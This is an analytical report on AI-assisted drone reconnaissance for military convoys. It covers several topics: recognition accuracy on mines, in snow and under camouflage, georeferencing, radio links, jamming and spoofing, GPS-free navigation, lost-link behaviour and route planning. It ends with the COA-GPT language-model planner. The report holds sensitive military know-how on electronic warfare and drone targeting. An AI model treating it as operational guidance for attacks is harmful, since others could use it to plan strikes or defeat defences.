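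Besides precision, researchers report recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. Average precision combines the two by averaging precision across levels of recall. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A stricter version averages the results for minimum overlaps from 50% to 95%, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

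A box around an object in a picture does not give the object's position on the ground. Garcia (2026), in *West Point Swarm Trooper research advances autonomous landmine detection*, describes how nine cadets at the U.S. Military Academy dealt with this in a project to find mines with a group of drones. The drone's own coordinates are an unreliable estimate of a mine's position, particularly when the drone is high and the mine is near the edge of the picture. In a photograph covering ground 150 m wide, a mine at the edge would be 75 m from the point below the drone. The cadets' software therefore also uses the drone's altitude, its orientation and the camera angle.

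The software locates an object by following a line from the camera through the object's pixel to the ground. On flat ground, an object at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical lies $h\tan\theta$ from the point below a drone at height $h$. From 100 m, an error of one degree in the camera's angle shifts the calculated position of an object directly below by 1.7 m and of one at 45 degrees by 3.5 m, enough to put a mine on the wrong side of a road. On a hillside, the software has to find where the line meets the elevation model, so an error in height also causes an error in position. If satellite navigation gives the drone a false position, every object's calculated position shifts by the same amount.

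The cadets had trouble with a rolling shutter, which records a picture line by line and distorts it when the drone moves fast. If recording takes a thirtieth of a second, a drone flying at 10 m/s moves 33 cm in that time, or about 12 pixels at 2.7 cm per pixel. They switched to a global shutter, which records the whole picture at once. One cadet called this the big difference between the previous year's difficulties and this year's success.

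### Trials on mines

In the West Point system, a soldier marks a search area and any no-fly zones on a mobile device, and the drones plan their own flight paths. Afterwards the soldier sees a heat map of where mines probably lie. A heat map suits uncertain finds because someone can still check the faint patches. The cadets flew tests in April 2026, but Garcia gives no detection rate.

In the British trial with replica mines, small drones relayed sensor data to army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the objects in varied terrain, according to Dstl's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* (2026). Dstl calls the trial a success and plans more this year to guide a purchase. But Dstl too leaves out how many of the replicas the operators found and how many false alarms they had, so nobody outside the project can judge how far to trust the system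 when it marks a stretch of road as clear.

*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) provides better numbers, although its images came from a ground robot rather than a drone. The researchers trained 35 recognition models from nine families on images of two kinds of replica mine on grass and gravel in Italy. They then tested the models on other Italian images and on images from the United States, which differed in the ground, the viewpoint and the appearance of the mines. Every model was less accurate on the American images.

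| Model | Recall, Italy | Recall, U.S. | Precision, Italy | Precision, U.S. | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 85% | 40% | 92% | 46% | 401 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 79% | 58% | 90% | 86% | 52 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 81% | 68% | 93% | 88% | 22 |

YOLOv12-Small had the best average precision of the 35 models in Italy, so a buyer who tested only on familiar ground would probably have chosen it. In the United States, it missed three in five mines. RF-DETR-Large kept most of its accuracy there but was about 18 times slower than YOLOv12-Small on the same powerful server chip, and a small drone has much less computing power.

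These figures are for detecting mines in single images. A drone passing over a mine photographs it several times, which should help unless the same tuft of grass hides it each time. The precision figures are probably too high for a real road, because about 81% of the American images contained a mine. Nearly all images of a real road would contain no mine, and each of those could produce a false alarm.

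Labelling errors in the test data can also account for part of the apparent failure on unfamiliar ground. The original labels for this dataset missed many mines and swapped the two mine types in the American images. Correcting the swap raised one model family's average score on those images from about 10% to 35%, without any change in the models' answers. An army that labels its own images in a hurry could make similar mistakes and then choose the wrong model.

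Lekhak and colleagues cite drone experiments from 2020 and 2021 that had already shown this loss of accuracy on new ground. One model's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 71.5% when the researchers tested it on images they had withheld completely from training. Accuracy also fell when the mine was partly buried or covered by vegetation.

### Snow, rain, fog and woodland

The most direct evidence on detecting vehicles in snow from drones comes from *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025). Li, Liu and colleagues trained a small model on three videos from northern Sweden and tested it on another, filmed from 250 m over 5 to 10 cm of fresh snow. The model found 45% of the vehicles, and 54% of its detections were correct, which means about 38 false alarms for every 100 vehicles in view.

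It is hard to say how much of this is due to snow, because the study has no snow-free comparison and each pixel in the test video covers about half the width of ground that it does in two of the three training videos. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic scenes that are identical except for the weather. It found that snow lowered average precision by 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on how closely the boxes had to fit the objects, and that bad weather mostly caused missed objects rather than false alarms. The study tested cameras that detect drones rather than cameras carried by them, but armies could copy its paired design.

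*Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) examined laser scans recorded by vehicles driving through severe winters in Michigan. Falling snow adds noise and false returns to such scans, yet detection sometimes improved in heavier snowfall. The paper attributes this to performance depending more on the objects than on the weather. A good result from one snowy day may therefore mean only that the vehicles in view that day were easy to detect.

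A model can also keep drawing a road that snow has hidden. *SnowyLane* (2025) tested lane detectors trained on summer driving images, in which white roadside posts stand out against green verges. In light snow the detectors still placed the lanes well in the flat image, but their performance in three dimensions fell by about 90%. They did well in the flat image partly because every rural road in the data had two lanes of a fixed width, and the detectors had learned that pattern. A model that has learned the same pattern could report a standard width for a road whose edge has collapsed under the snow.

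*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) found that dense fog and a high viewpoint blurred objects in drone images until detection models confused them with the background, which led to false detections.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the fairest test of how off-the-shelf models handle rain and trees. It tested eight families of publicly available models on new military footage that only the project's partners can see, so no model could have learned from it. The drone footage came from France and included some rain, and trees hid some of the objects in the dataset. The models only had to find people and vehicles, not name the type of vehicle. The best model's average precision approached 30%.

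Further training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results from the air, but all the models still struggled with small objects, and the researchers conclude that training on military images remains crucial. With such training, models would probably score well above 30%. The French part is also small, with 654 frames from 13 videos, but it is still a strong reason not to send a stock model to look for vehicles along an unfamiliar road.

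### Why camouflage and decoys mislead a model

A recognition model learns whichever features separated the classes in its training images. These might be a tank's outline, the contrast between a dark vehicle and a pale road, or something accidental in the background. Camouflage removes some of those features and a new season changes others, so the model misses objects. A decoy imitates the features of a real vehicle and causes a false alarm. The false alarm may have a high score, because the score reflects only how closely an object resembles the training images.

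Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affected a model's ability to tell similar military vehicles apart. The model's average precision, by the stricter measure, was 86.6 out of 100 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. By type of camouflage, it was 54.1 for branches and other foliage, 60.4 for nets, and 75.4 for multispectral camouflage, a covering that changes the vehicle's surface but leaves most of its shape visible.

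The pictures were taken close up from the ground, and a person could usually still see that there was a vehicle in them. The model mainly had trouble naming the type, but in images from a drone, the first difficulty would often be finding the vehicle at all. A convoy commander may only need to know that something large is parked under a net beside the road. The exact type matters more if someone wants to use the finding for an attack.

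Stein and colleagues tested pictures of real vehicles, so their results don't show how often a model would mistake a decoy for a real vehicle. That question is becoming more pressing because, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed systems in the Army's new concept of operations.

### What retraining, another sensor or another angle can repair

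Retraining works when the object is visible but looks unfamiliar. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training pictures, and the score for camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9. Covering parts of the pictures with plain black bars instead raised it to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles, which takes almost no effort. The artificial foliage and nets were convincing, but the artificial multispectral camouflage was not. Training with it did not improve results for that type until the researchers had adapted the editing model with 14 pairs of images.

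Training on unlabelled footage can also improve recognition. Li and colleagues first trained a model on Swedish drone video in which nobody had marked the vehicles, and recall on the snowy test video rose from 45% to 56%. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, giving 2.8% for a test on separate videos in the introduction but 11.6 points of average precision in the results table. If the table is right, the method is useful for an army, which collects such footage whenever it flies drones.

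British soldiers can already adapt one vision system, ANVIL, within 24 hours. According to Dstl, it is the first in which soldiers led the development of the models, and it is meant to save operators time and mental effort. The teams on Salisbury Plain also retrained models in the field in 2026. Dstl gives no accuracy figures for ANVIL, before or after retraining. Snow can change a landscape overnight, so a unit needs to retrain a model quickly, but it also needs to test the model on fresh local images before relying on it. The UK government reported that in 2022 a joint British and American team wrote "model cards" that described each model's strengths and weaknesses for its users. A card that listed the seasons and terrain in the training images would at least warn an operator in winter if the model was trained only on summer images.

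Retraining can't recover something that never reached the camera. A second sensor may, if it responds to a different physical property. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, put three kinds of camera on one drone:

- An infrared camera records heat, such as that from an engine, but special coatings and insulation can weaken the contrast.
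- A multispectral camera records many narrow bands of light and can separate paint or netting from real leaves, but changes in daylight affect it.
- A polarisation camera records the direction in which light waves vibrate after reflection, which brings out smooth artificial surfaces. Camouflage fabric and nets can weaken the effect.

A separate model examines the pictures from each of the three cameras. The software then looks for places where two models detect an object, and uses the third as a further check. The system reached an average precision of 82.7% at the 50% overlap limit on the researchers' own set of 3,726 samples. The vehicles filled only 0.014% to 0.031% of the picture, or roughly 310 to 680 pixels in a frame from the multispectral camera. The result is encouraging, but it isn't comparable with the scores of Stein and colleagues, who used a stricter measure, other vehicles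 and a different viewpoint. It also comes from one team's data, and the tests on mines give good reason to expect a lower score elsewhere.

The right extra sensor depends on what is hidden. In a comparison over a seeded minefield, cited by Lekhak and colleagues, ordinary colour cameras found the most objects in plain view, while methods such as metal detection and ground-penetrating radar were more useful for metallic or buried ones. Some of these sensors are still heavy for a small drone. Major Mark Fetters, who leads the British Army's work on future bomb-disposal equipment, expects more of them to fit as they become smaller and use less power. Adding cameras won't help where closed canopy or muddy water blocks the view of all of them.

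The easiest way to improve recognition is to view the object from another angle, which a drone group can do without new equipment. A second drone may see under the edge of a tree, past a patch of glare or along the side of a bridge. Two angles also make it possible to measure height, which can reveal that an apparent vehicle is only a flat shape on the ground. The benefit is smaller if both drones use the same model. If a model finds 40% of mines in one look, two fully independent looks would find 64%, but a model that wasn't trained on mines in that kind of soil may miss the same ones twice. A solid decoy with the right shape could look real from every side, in which case the operator needs other evidence, such as engine heat or fresh tracks leading up to it.

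## How drones keep contact and know their position

Drones use radio to send what they find to the operator or to one another, and most also rely on radio signals from navigation satellites to work out their position. An operator needs the picture to look for fresh tracks beside a suspected decoy, and a convoy needs mines to be mapped on the right stretch of road. Distance, hills and enemy interference can disrupt either kind of signal.

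### What passes over the links

The operator sends commands, such as a new waypoint or an order to return. The drones send back position reports, findings, pictures and video. A finding is a short text record of an object's class, confidence score, position and time. The table assumes six drones flying at 10 m/s and uses round figures for the sizes.

| What is sent | Assumption for each drone | Six drones together |
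|---|---|---|
| Commands | 200 bytes every 10 seconds | About 1 kbit/s |
| Position reports | 100 bytes a second | 4.8 kbit/s |
| Findings as text | 1 kB a second | 48 kbit/s |
| Findings with a small cropped picture | 50 kB a second | 2.4 Mbit/s |
| Video | 4 Mbit/s | 24 Mbit/s |
| Full photographs for mapping | 8 MB every 2 seconds | 192 Mbit/s |

Sending text findings instead of video cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. It also lets the drones work with a much weaker signal. The most data that a radio channel can carry is

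$$C = B\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $B$ is the width of the channel in hertz and $S/N$ is the signal's power divided by that of the noise. In a channel 10 MHz wide, 24 Mbit/s needs a signal at least 4.3 times as strong as the noise. For 48 kbit/s, about 0.003 times is enough, which is roughly 1,300 times weaker. Over open ground, where power falls with the square of the distance, that corresponds to about 36 times the range. Real radios fall well short of this limit and a hill can block both signals, but findings can often get through long after the video has frozen.

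An operator who receives findings only as text has no means to check them. UAV-SwarmAgent reported 37 frames in its median mission, and as lines of text they would look alike except for their confidence scores. A cropped picture with each finding would let the operator reject many of the false alarms. All 37 crops would take less than a second to send at 24 Mbit/s and about five minutes at 48 kbit/s, so crops seem a good compromise on a weak link.

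The drone sends no crops of objects that the recognition model missed, so a person could catch them only by looking at the full frames. A tight crop of a truck also cuts out the tracks behind it and the edge of the road. The drones should therefore keep the full frames on board, so that the operator can request any of them during the flight and examine the rest after landing.

Photographs for an elevation model usually have to wait until then anyway. With the overlap described earlier, a corridor 6 km long and 400 m wide needs about 2,100 photographs, or 17 GB. Sending them at 24 Mbit/s would take more than an hour and a half, three times the battery life in the earlier examples.

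### Every drone linked to one base station

In the simplest arrangement, each drone has its own link to a base station near the operator. If one link fails, the other drones carry on, but if the base station fails, the operator loses contact with the whole group.

The video link is the first thing to limit a drone's range. RUSI notes that high-definition links can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, although newer transmitters reach 10 km or more. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, Molloy quotes someone whose unit used better antennas and signal boosters to extend an off-the-shelf drone's range from 3 km to 15 km, given luck and no enemy interference.

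Terrain can cut a link at much shorter distances. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot steers using video goggles. He considers the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using them. The drones began to lose contact near the ground, and a hill or tall building could make a place unreachable. Losing line of sight also caused dropouts in DARPA's OFFSET trials.

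If the base antenna stands 2 m high and a hill 2 km away rises 50 m, the line of sight over the hilltop climbs 24 m per kilometre. A drone 6 km from the base then has to fly at 146 m or higher to stay in view. At that height, each pixel of the camera in the earlier example covers 4 cm of ground instead of 2.7 cm. A drone searching for mines from 10 m at that distance would have no contact.

Satellite links work where hills block ground radio, but they make the unit dependent on whoever runs the satellites. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that the block was already weakening Russia's ability to target Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Ukraine also relies heavily on commercial satellites. *Mapping the MilTech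 War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ukrainian forces have adapted by combining satellite and ground links, treating poor connections as normal and processing more data near the front.

A drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 km for January 2026. The cable can snag on trees, though, and Jajcay writes that such drones can't really double back or circle. They are therefore poorly suited to searching in parallel strips, and several drones' cables could tangle over the same area. A single one could still be useful for looking inside an underpass or a large culvert, where a radio link would probably fail. Some of Molloy's interviewees describe cable-guided flights through tunnels and down stairwells.

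### Drones that relay for one another

In a mesh, drones pass on one another's messages, so a drone behind a hill can reach the operator through a neighbour above it. The neighbour uses radio time for every message it repeats. Take six drones spaced out along a road, each within range only of the next. The nearest drone's video needs one transmission to reach the base, and the farthest drone's needs six. If they all share one channel and only one can transmit at a time, $n$ drones sending at rate $r$ need a total capacity of

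$$r\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

For six video streams, that comes to 84 Mbit/s instead of 24. Twelve drones would need 312 Mbit/s. Six drones sending only text findings would need 168 kbit/s. Real networks do better when they can use several channels or let distant drones transmit at the same time, but the capacity needed to relay video still rises quickly as the group grows. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that current limits in communication and reliability favour small teams of people and machines over autonomous swarms.

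A long chain is also fragile. If each connection works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a message gets across six of them only 74% of the time. Losing the third drone cuts off the three beyond it unless they have another route. Extra drones can provide one, but a drone holding its place as a relay isn't free to search elsewhere. On a single road, this may barely slow the search. In the earlier example of a 6-kilometre corridor, a third and fourth drone saved no search time, so a unit that had them could use them as relays.

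Simpler forms of relaying are already common in war. Molloy reports that Ukrainian forces have used hovering drones to extend radio links over difficult terrain, including under heavy jamming. The Institute for the Study of War says Russia has used mesh networks for long-range drone communications since late 2025. Neither source gives figures for how reliable the links are.

### Drones that part and meet again

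If the drones can't maintain a continuous network, they can search out of contact and meet at agreed times to exchange data. In *FlyKites* (2025), a system for exploration by several robots, each robot meets two neighbours in turn, which links the whole team in a ring. At each meeting, they exchange data and agree when and where to meet next. Some robots also return to the operator with what they have gathered. Robots that meet by chance exchange data without arranging another meeting, which keeps the number of scheduled meetings from growing.

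Six drones in a ring are at most three meetings apart. If each drone waits up to five minutes for its next meeting, a finding could take 15 minutes to reach the drone that is returning to the operator, and that drone must then fly home. A vehicle spotted beside the road may have left by then. Meetings also leave less time for searching. A drone that flies 500 m out of its way and back loses 100 s at 10 m/s, and two such detours take as long as searching one 2-kilometre strip.

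Designers disagree about how strictly robots should keep to scheduled meetings. *BodyGuards* (2026), which uses the same ring, lets robots change their search plans between meetings, because one may finish its local search early and waste time waiting for the other. Fixed meetings are even less efficient when reaching them requires a long detour. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026), each robot estimates how hard it would be to get back in touch when a scheduled window opens, and tries only if it would be easy. That suits a search with little to report. In a reconnaissance group, each robot should also weigh how important its news is, because a finding such as a collapsed bridge is worth a long detour.

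A project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute with the U.S. Army's ground vehicle centre applies the idea directly to reconnaissance. It began at the end of 2024 and concerns a small village where fog, dust and obstacles limit what any one drone can see. Automotive Research Center's *Autonomous Multi-UAV Reconnaissance in a Complex Environment* sets out the planned sequence:

1. A platoon leader defines the reconnaissance tasks.
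2. The drones take off, negotiate who does what, and schedule the times and places of their meetings.
3. Each drone flies to its task and carries it out.
4. It then relays its data to the platoon leader or goes to a meeting and merges them with the data of other drones.

The drones are to meet where they have already mapped the ground and found no danger or jamming. The researchers want meetings to be rare enough to save time but early enough to share urgent news, such as the failure of a critical task. They also expect some drones to fail, so the rest must be able to reassign tasks in flight. They acknowledge that their goals conflict, because sending two drones to the same task makes success more likely but lengthens the mission, as does covering more ground.

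The project also aims to store important data on more than one drone. If each drone has a 30% chance of being lost and the losses are independent, the chance of losing a finding is 30% with one copy, 9% with two and 2.7% with three. The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because one jammer or storm can bring down several drones in the same area.

When drones merge their data, the software can mistake copies of one detection for separate sightings and overestimate the probability of a finding. Suppose the chance that a crater is present is 50%, and one detection raises it to 80%. If the software counted three copies of that detection as separate sightings, it would raise the chance to over 98%. Each finding therefore needs a permanent label identifying the drone, time and original image, so that the software can recognise copies. The Automotive Research Center's description of the project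 gives aims and methods but no test results, so it doesn't show whether the drones can do all this in a real village.

### What jamming and spoofing do

Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with interference, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Jamming the control link stops commands from reaching the drone. If jamming affects the drone's transmissions, the operator loses the video and findings, though the drone may still be flying and recording normally. Jamming satellite navigation forces the drone to estimate its position another way.

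These effects don't always occur together. Schwennesen writes in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, but that video is an acute weakness for both sides. This fits the arithmetic above, since video needs a far stronger signal than control commands do. A reconnaissance group may therefore keep flying well while delivering much less evidence than the operator expected.

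Spoofing can be more harmful to a map than jamming. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, while a spoofed one can report a plausible wrong position, which shifts the recorded location of everything the drone finds. One defence is to compare the reported position with other sensors or a fixed landmark. If a bridge appears 200 m from its known location, the operator should distrust every finding from that flight until someone explains the difference.

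False commands are another danger. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer said his unit could for a time make some Russian drones disconnect from their operators and fall. Drones also avoid areas of strong interference, and the longer routes leave them less range for the search.

An enemy may learn from a drone's link without disrupting it. Molloy's interviewees say that anyone with a suitable receiver could watch the older analogue video, while newer digital links can be protected in ways that make this much harder. A force that checks a road using a drone with an unprotected video link could reveal that it plans to use that road.

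Friendly forces can also disrupt drone flights. Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for a free frequency, and Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers switched them on when they heard any drone, without knowing whose it was. A group of six drones needs a safe distance between the drones, and its frequencies need to be cleared with neighbouring units before takeoff.

### How many drones electronic warfare brings down

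According to Jajcay's own records of his team's flights in 2024 and 2025, enemy jamming caused 31% of sorties to fail. About 3% more failed because his own side switched on its jammers without warning, and at least another 3% failed because of interference from other drones.

Applying the 31% to a reconnaissance group would be risky. Jajcay doesn't say how many sorties he counted. If there were 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 40% because of chance alone. His drones used cheap analogue radios and had to fly low into defended places, while reconnaissance drones can often stay higher and farther away. His commanders sometimes insisted on flights when they were almost certain jammers were active, which raised the rate. On the other hand, the figure leaves out missions the team declined because of interference.

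Officials and units usually report the other side's losses. *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* cites the head of electronic warfare in Ukraine's Ground Forces, who credits his service with stopping more than half of Russian aerial targets. He has an obvious interest in a high number and doesn't explain how the targets were counted. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*, a regiment counts 696 drones that it suppressed, including 646 FPV drones. That is about 37 a day, but the share lost can't be calculated without the number that got through.

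A single rate for the whole war probably wouldn't mean much even with perfect records. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that the effect of jamming varies with equipment quality, frequency, terrain and weather. Molloy also finds that jamming along the front leaves some frequencies unjammed.

Jajcay's figure is still a useful warning for planning. In the earlier example of a square search area, four drones could finish without changing batteries even if one failed at takeoff. If each drone has a 31% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing no more than one is only 63%. A whole army can absorb such losses, but a platoon with four drones may end up with only half the area mapped.

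### Estimating position without satellites

A drone that loses satellite navigation can fall back on inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the acceleration to get speed, and adds up the speed to get distance. A small constant error $b$ in the acceleration therefore grows into a position error of

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

An error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the position off by 18 m after one minute, 450 m after five and 1.8 km after ten. A drone can estimate part of this error while it still has satellite signals and subtract it later. Errors in measured rotation increase the position error, because the software may then count part of gravity as movement. Inertial sensors alone can bridge a short gap in satellite signals, but a cheap set isn't accurate enough for a whole search.

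A downward camera slows the drift. The software follows distinctive points on the ground from one frame to the next. If they shift by $d$ on the sensor, the drone has moved $hd/f$, where $h$ is its height above the ground and $f$ is the focal length. An error in height causes an equal percentage error in distance. Suppose a drone flies 100 m above its takeoff point, over a road that has risen by 5 m. Its true height is 95 m, so software that uses 100 m overestimates the distance by about 5%, or 53 m per kilometre. A laser that measures height above the ground removes most of this error. Snow, still water and darkness cause the same trouble here as in mapping.

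A drone can remove the accumulated drift by matching the ground below it to a stored map. Its software compares the camera's view with reference images and looks for the best fit. Each good match gives a new position, so the error doesn't keep growing during the flight. According to The Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's military intelligence agency found such a system, called Susanin, on a recent version of Russia's Geran-4 drone.

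The method is least reliable where the ground has changed, and commanders often order reconnaissance to check for such changes. Fresh snow or shelling can prevent a match, and two similar fields can produce a false one. Bridges and road junctions are good landmarks unless they have been destroyed. Software should accept a match only if it agrees with the drone's estimated movement since the last match. Otherwise, it should report a larger uncertainty in the drone's position.

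Drones in a group can also measure the distances between them by timing radio signals, and a drone with a good position can help others that have lost theirs. This requires a working link, which jamming may have disrupted along with their positioning. If the helping drone's position is wrong, it passes the error on to the rest of the group.

Each finding needs an estimate of its position error, however the drone worked out its position. Suppose two drones each report a crater, with a typical error of 30 m along the road. The typical error in the distance between the craters is $\sqrt{30^2 + 30^2}$, or about 42 m. If the reports are 40 m apart, the software can't determine from the positions alone whether the road has one crater or two. It should keep both reports until someone compares the pictures, because merging them could hide a second crater.

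### What a drone does when it loses contact

Before takeoff, the operator sets what a drone should do if it loses the link. Drones may land or fly back to the launch point, according to StrategyPage's *Winning*. The Kyiv Independent describes others that fly on or return to the last place where they had a stable signal.

| Lost-link behaviour | Main advantage | Main cost to the search |
|---|---|---|
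| Return | May save the drone and its stored pictures | Leaves ground unsearched, and may lead an enemy to the operator |
| Wait | Lets the drone resume if the signal comes back | Uses up the battery |
| Continue | Completes more of the search plan | Delays or prevents correction by the operator |
| Land | Keeps the drone out of the way of other aircraft | May lose the drone and its pictures, or let an enemy collect them |

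Returning, which seems the safest choice, works only if the drone knows where it is. A drone with a false position may fly to the wrong place. Returning at every brief dropout would also make it impossible to search a valley behind a hill. Soldiers told The Kyiv Independent about drones that turned back when they lost the signal and went forward again when it came back, which could keep them circling in one place until they ran out of fuel. Limiting the number of attempts would prevent this, for example by making the drone return to base after the second failure.

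Continuing without contact makes the fullest use of a drone whose onboard software can navigate and recognise objects by itself. At 10 m/s it can fly 6 km in ten minutes, the full length of the road in the earlier example. During that time the operator can't add a forgotten side road, correct a wrong camera setting or call the drone back if friendly troops move into the area. The commander therefore has to decide before takeoff how long a drone may continue without contact.

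One workable compromise is to let a drone that has lost its link keep searching for a fixed time, then fly to a place where it is likely to regain the link, with enough battery left to get home. The other drones would know where to expect it and could keep clear of its route. If it failed to appear, they could take over its unsearched waypoints. RUSI's Tollast says making drones change route or return automatically when they meet electronic warfare would not be technically difficult. Choosing the time limit is probably harder, because a longer limit lets the drone finish more of the search but leaves the operator uninformed for longer.

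### Why a silent stretch of road isn't a clear one

When drones send only text findings, an empty road and a drone that has stopped transmitting can look the same on the operator's screen, since neither produces a new finding. For the operator to tell them apart, the drones must also report which ground they have photographed, when, and from what height. These reports are small enough to send over even a weak link. The map can then separately show the ground the drones have searched without finding anything, the ground they haven't reached, and the ground whose pictures haven't arrived yet.

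Silence can even be a reason for more suspicion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an enemy is watching a stretch of road. Assume that a drone falls silent in 40% of flights over a watched stretch and in 10% of flights over an unwatched one. If a drone gets through to a watched stretch, it finds the enemy 80% of the time, and it never raises a false alarm. The chance of an enemy then depends on what the operator has received:

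| What the operator has received | Chance of an enemy |
|---|---|
| A completed search with no finding | 1.5% |
| Nothing, because no drone has flown there | 10% |
| Nothing, because the drone fell silent there | 31% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and many drones will fall silent for harmless reasons. Jajcay reports that about a quarter of his team's drones had a fault that prevented takeoff, and that batteries often died in flight. But a display that coloured all three stretches green would hide a twentyfold difference in risk. The stretch where the drone fell silent should stay marked as unknown, with the time of the last contact, until another drone or a ground scout has checked it.

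## How software proposes a route and a plan for the troops

Software can use the drones' map and findings to propose a movement plan for the troops in two ways. A route search calculates the path across a map with the lowest total penalty. A language model uses the order, the maps and the reports to draft courses of action, the military term for possible ways of carrying out a mission. Anyone can check the sums in a route search. The language model can deal with much more of the commander's problem, but its mistakes are harder to find.

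### Searching a cost map

A cost map divides the ground into cells, perhaps 10 m wide. Each cell has a travel time $t$, which depends on the surface and on the slope in the elevation model, and a risk $r$, here the chance of meeting an enemy. The program looks for the path with the smallest total of

$$\sum_i \left(t_i + \lambda r_i\right)$$

where $\lambda$ converts risk into minutes. The staff should remove any cell that the vehicles can't cross, such as a bridge with too low a load class. If they only gave it a high cost, the program might still send trucks over it when every other route was long.

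Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, works like this:

1. Give the starting cell a total of zero and every other cell a total of infinity.
2. Pick the unfinished cell with the lowest total and mark it as finished.
3. For each unfinished neighbour, add the cost of entering it to that total. If the sum is lower than the neighbour's current total, replace the total and record which cell the path came from.
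4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the destination is finished, then trace the recorded cells back to the start.

No cell has a negative cost, so no later detour can lower the total of a finished cell. A*, a faster variant, picks cells by their total plus an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the time to reach the destination in a straight line at top speed. Because this estimate is never too high, A* finds a path with the same total cost and usually examines fewer cells.

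A 10 km by 10 km area divided into 10 m squares has a million cells, which an ordinary laptop can search in seconds. If a drone finds that a bridge is down, the staff can delete the bridge from the map and get a new route almost at once.

### What the commander has to decide

Suppose route A takes 20 minutes with a total risk of 0.10, and route B takes 24 minutes with a total risk of 0.02. Route A's score is $20 + 0.10\lambda$ and route B's is $24 + 0.02\lambda$. A lower score is better, so route B is better when $0.08\lambda > 4$, that is, when $\lambda$ is over 50 minutes.

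| λ in minutes | Cost of A | Cost of B | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.0 | 24.4 | A |
| 50 | 25.0 | 25.0 | Tie |
| 100 | 30.0 | 26.0 | B |

If $\lambda$ is 50 minutes, each percentage point of risk counts as much as half a minute of travel. The right value depends on how much a delay would harm the mission and what losses the commander will accept, which drone images can't show. A commander sending a badly wounded soldier to a surgeon might set it low, and one moving water that nobody needs before evening might set it high. If the software comes with a default value, the programmer has made this decision for both commanders.

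Few commanders will have a value of $\lambda$ in mind, so the staff could instead ask how many minutes the commander would spend to cut the risk from 10% to 2%. If the answer is more than four minutes, route B is the better choice.

The risk figures need as much care as $\lambda$. Travel times are mostly measured, but the risks depend partly on a recognition model that may have missed something. If route B's true risk is 0.06, it is the better choice only when $\lambda$ exceeds 100 minutes. A commander with a $\lambda$ of 60 should then take route A, although the program would recommend B.

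A search for the route with the lowest score also favours places that the map scores too low, so unknown ground needs its own risk estimate. Suppose route C takes 22 minutes and crosses the stretch where a drone stopped transmitting. If the map assigns no risk where nothing was found, then at a $\lambda$ of 60 route C scores 22 and beats A at 26 and B at 25.2. With the 31% chance of an enemy from the earlier example, it scores 40.6 and comes last.

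Adding up the risks of many cells can also cause errors. If one enemy party has a 10% chance of watching 300 m of road, and the map gives each of the thirty cells there a risk of 0.10, the total is 3, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The map should spread the 0.10 across the stretch. Even for independent risks, a plain sum is slightly too high. Replacing $r$ with $-\ln(1-r)$ corrects this. Applying the correction to the totals for routes A and B moves the tie from 50 minutes to about 47.

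A weighted sum can also hide a reasonable compromise. Suppose route D takes 22.5 minutes with a risk of 0.07. It beats route A only if $\lambda$ is over 83 minutes and route B only if $\lambda$ is under 30, so the program never chooses it. Yet a commander who must arrive within 23 minutes and wants the lowest risk should take it. A better program would show every route that no other route beats on both time and risk.

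### COA-GPT, an early language-model planner

Troops need more than a route. They also need a plan for which unit moves first, who guards the crossing and what the convoy should do if the bridge fails. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft this larger plan. They gave it an objective, a description of the terrain, excerpts from military doctrine and a list of every unit with its position. The model returned a short account of the strategy and one command for each unit, in a fixed format that a program could read. It wrote a draft in seconds, and a person could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

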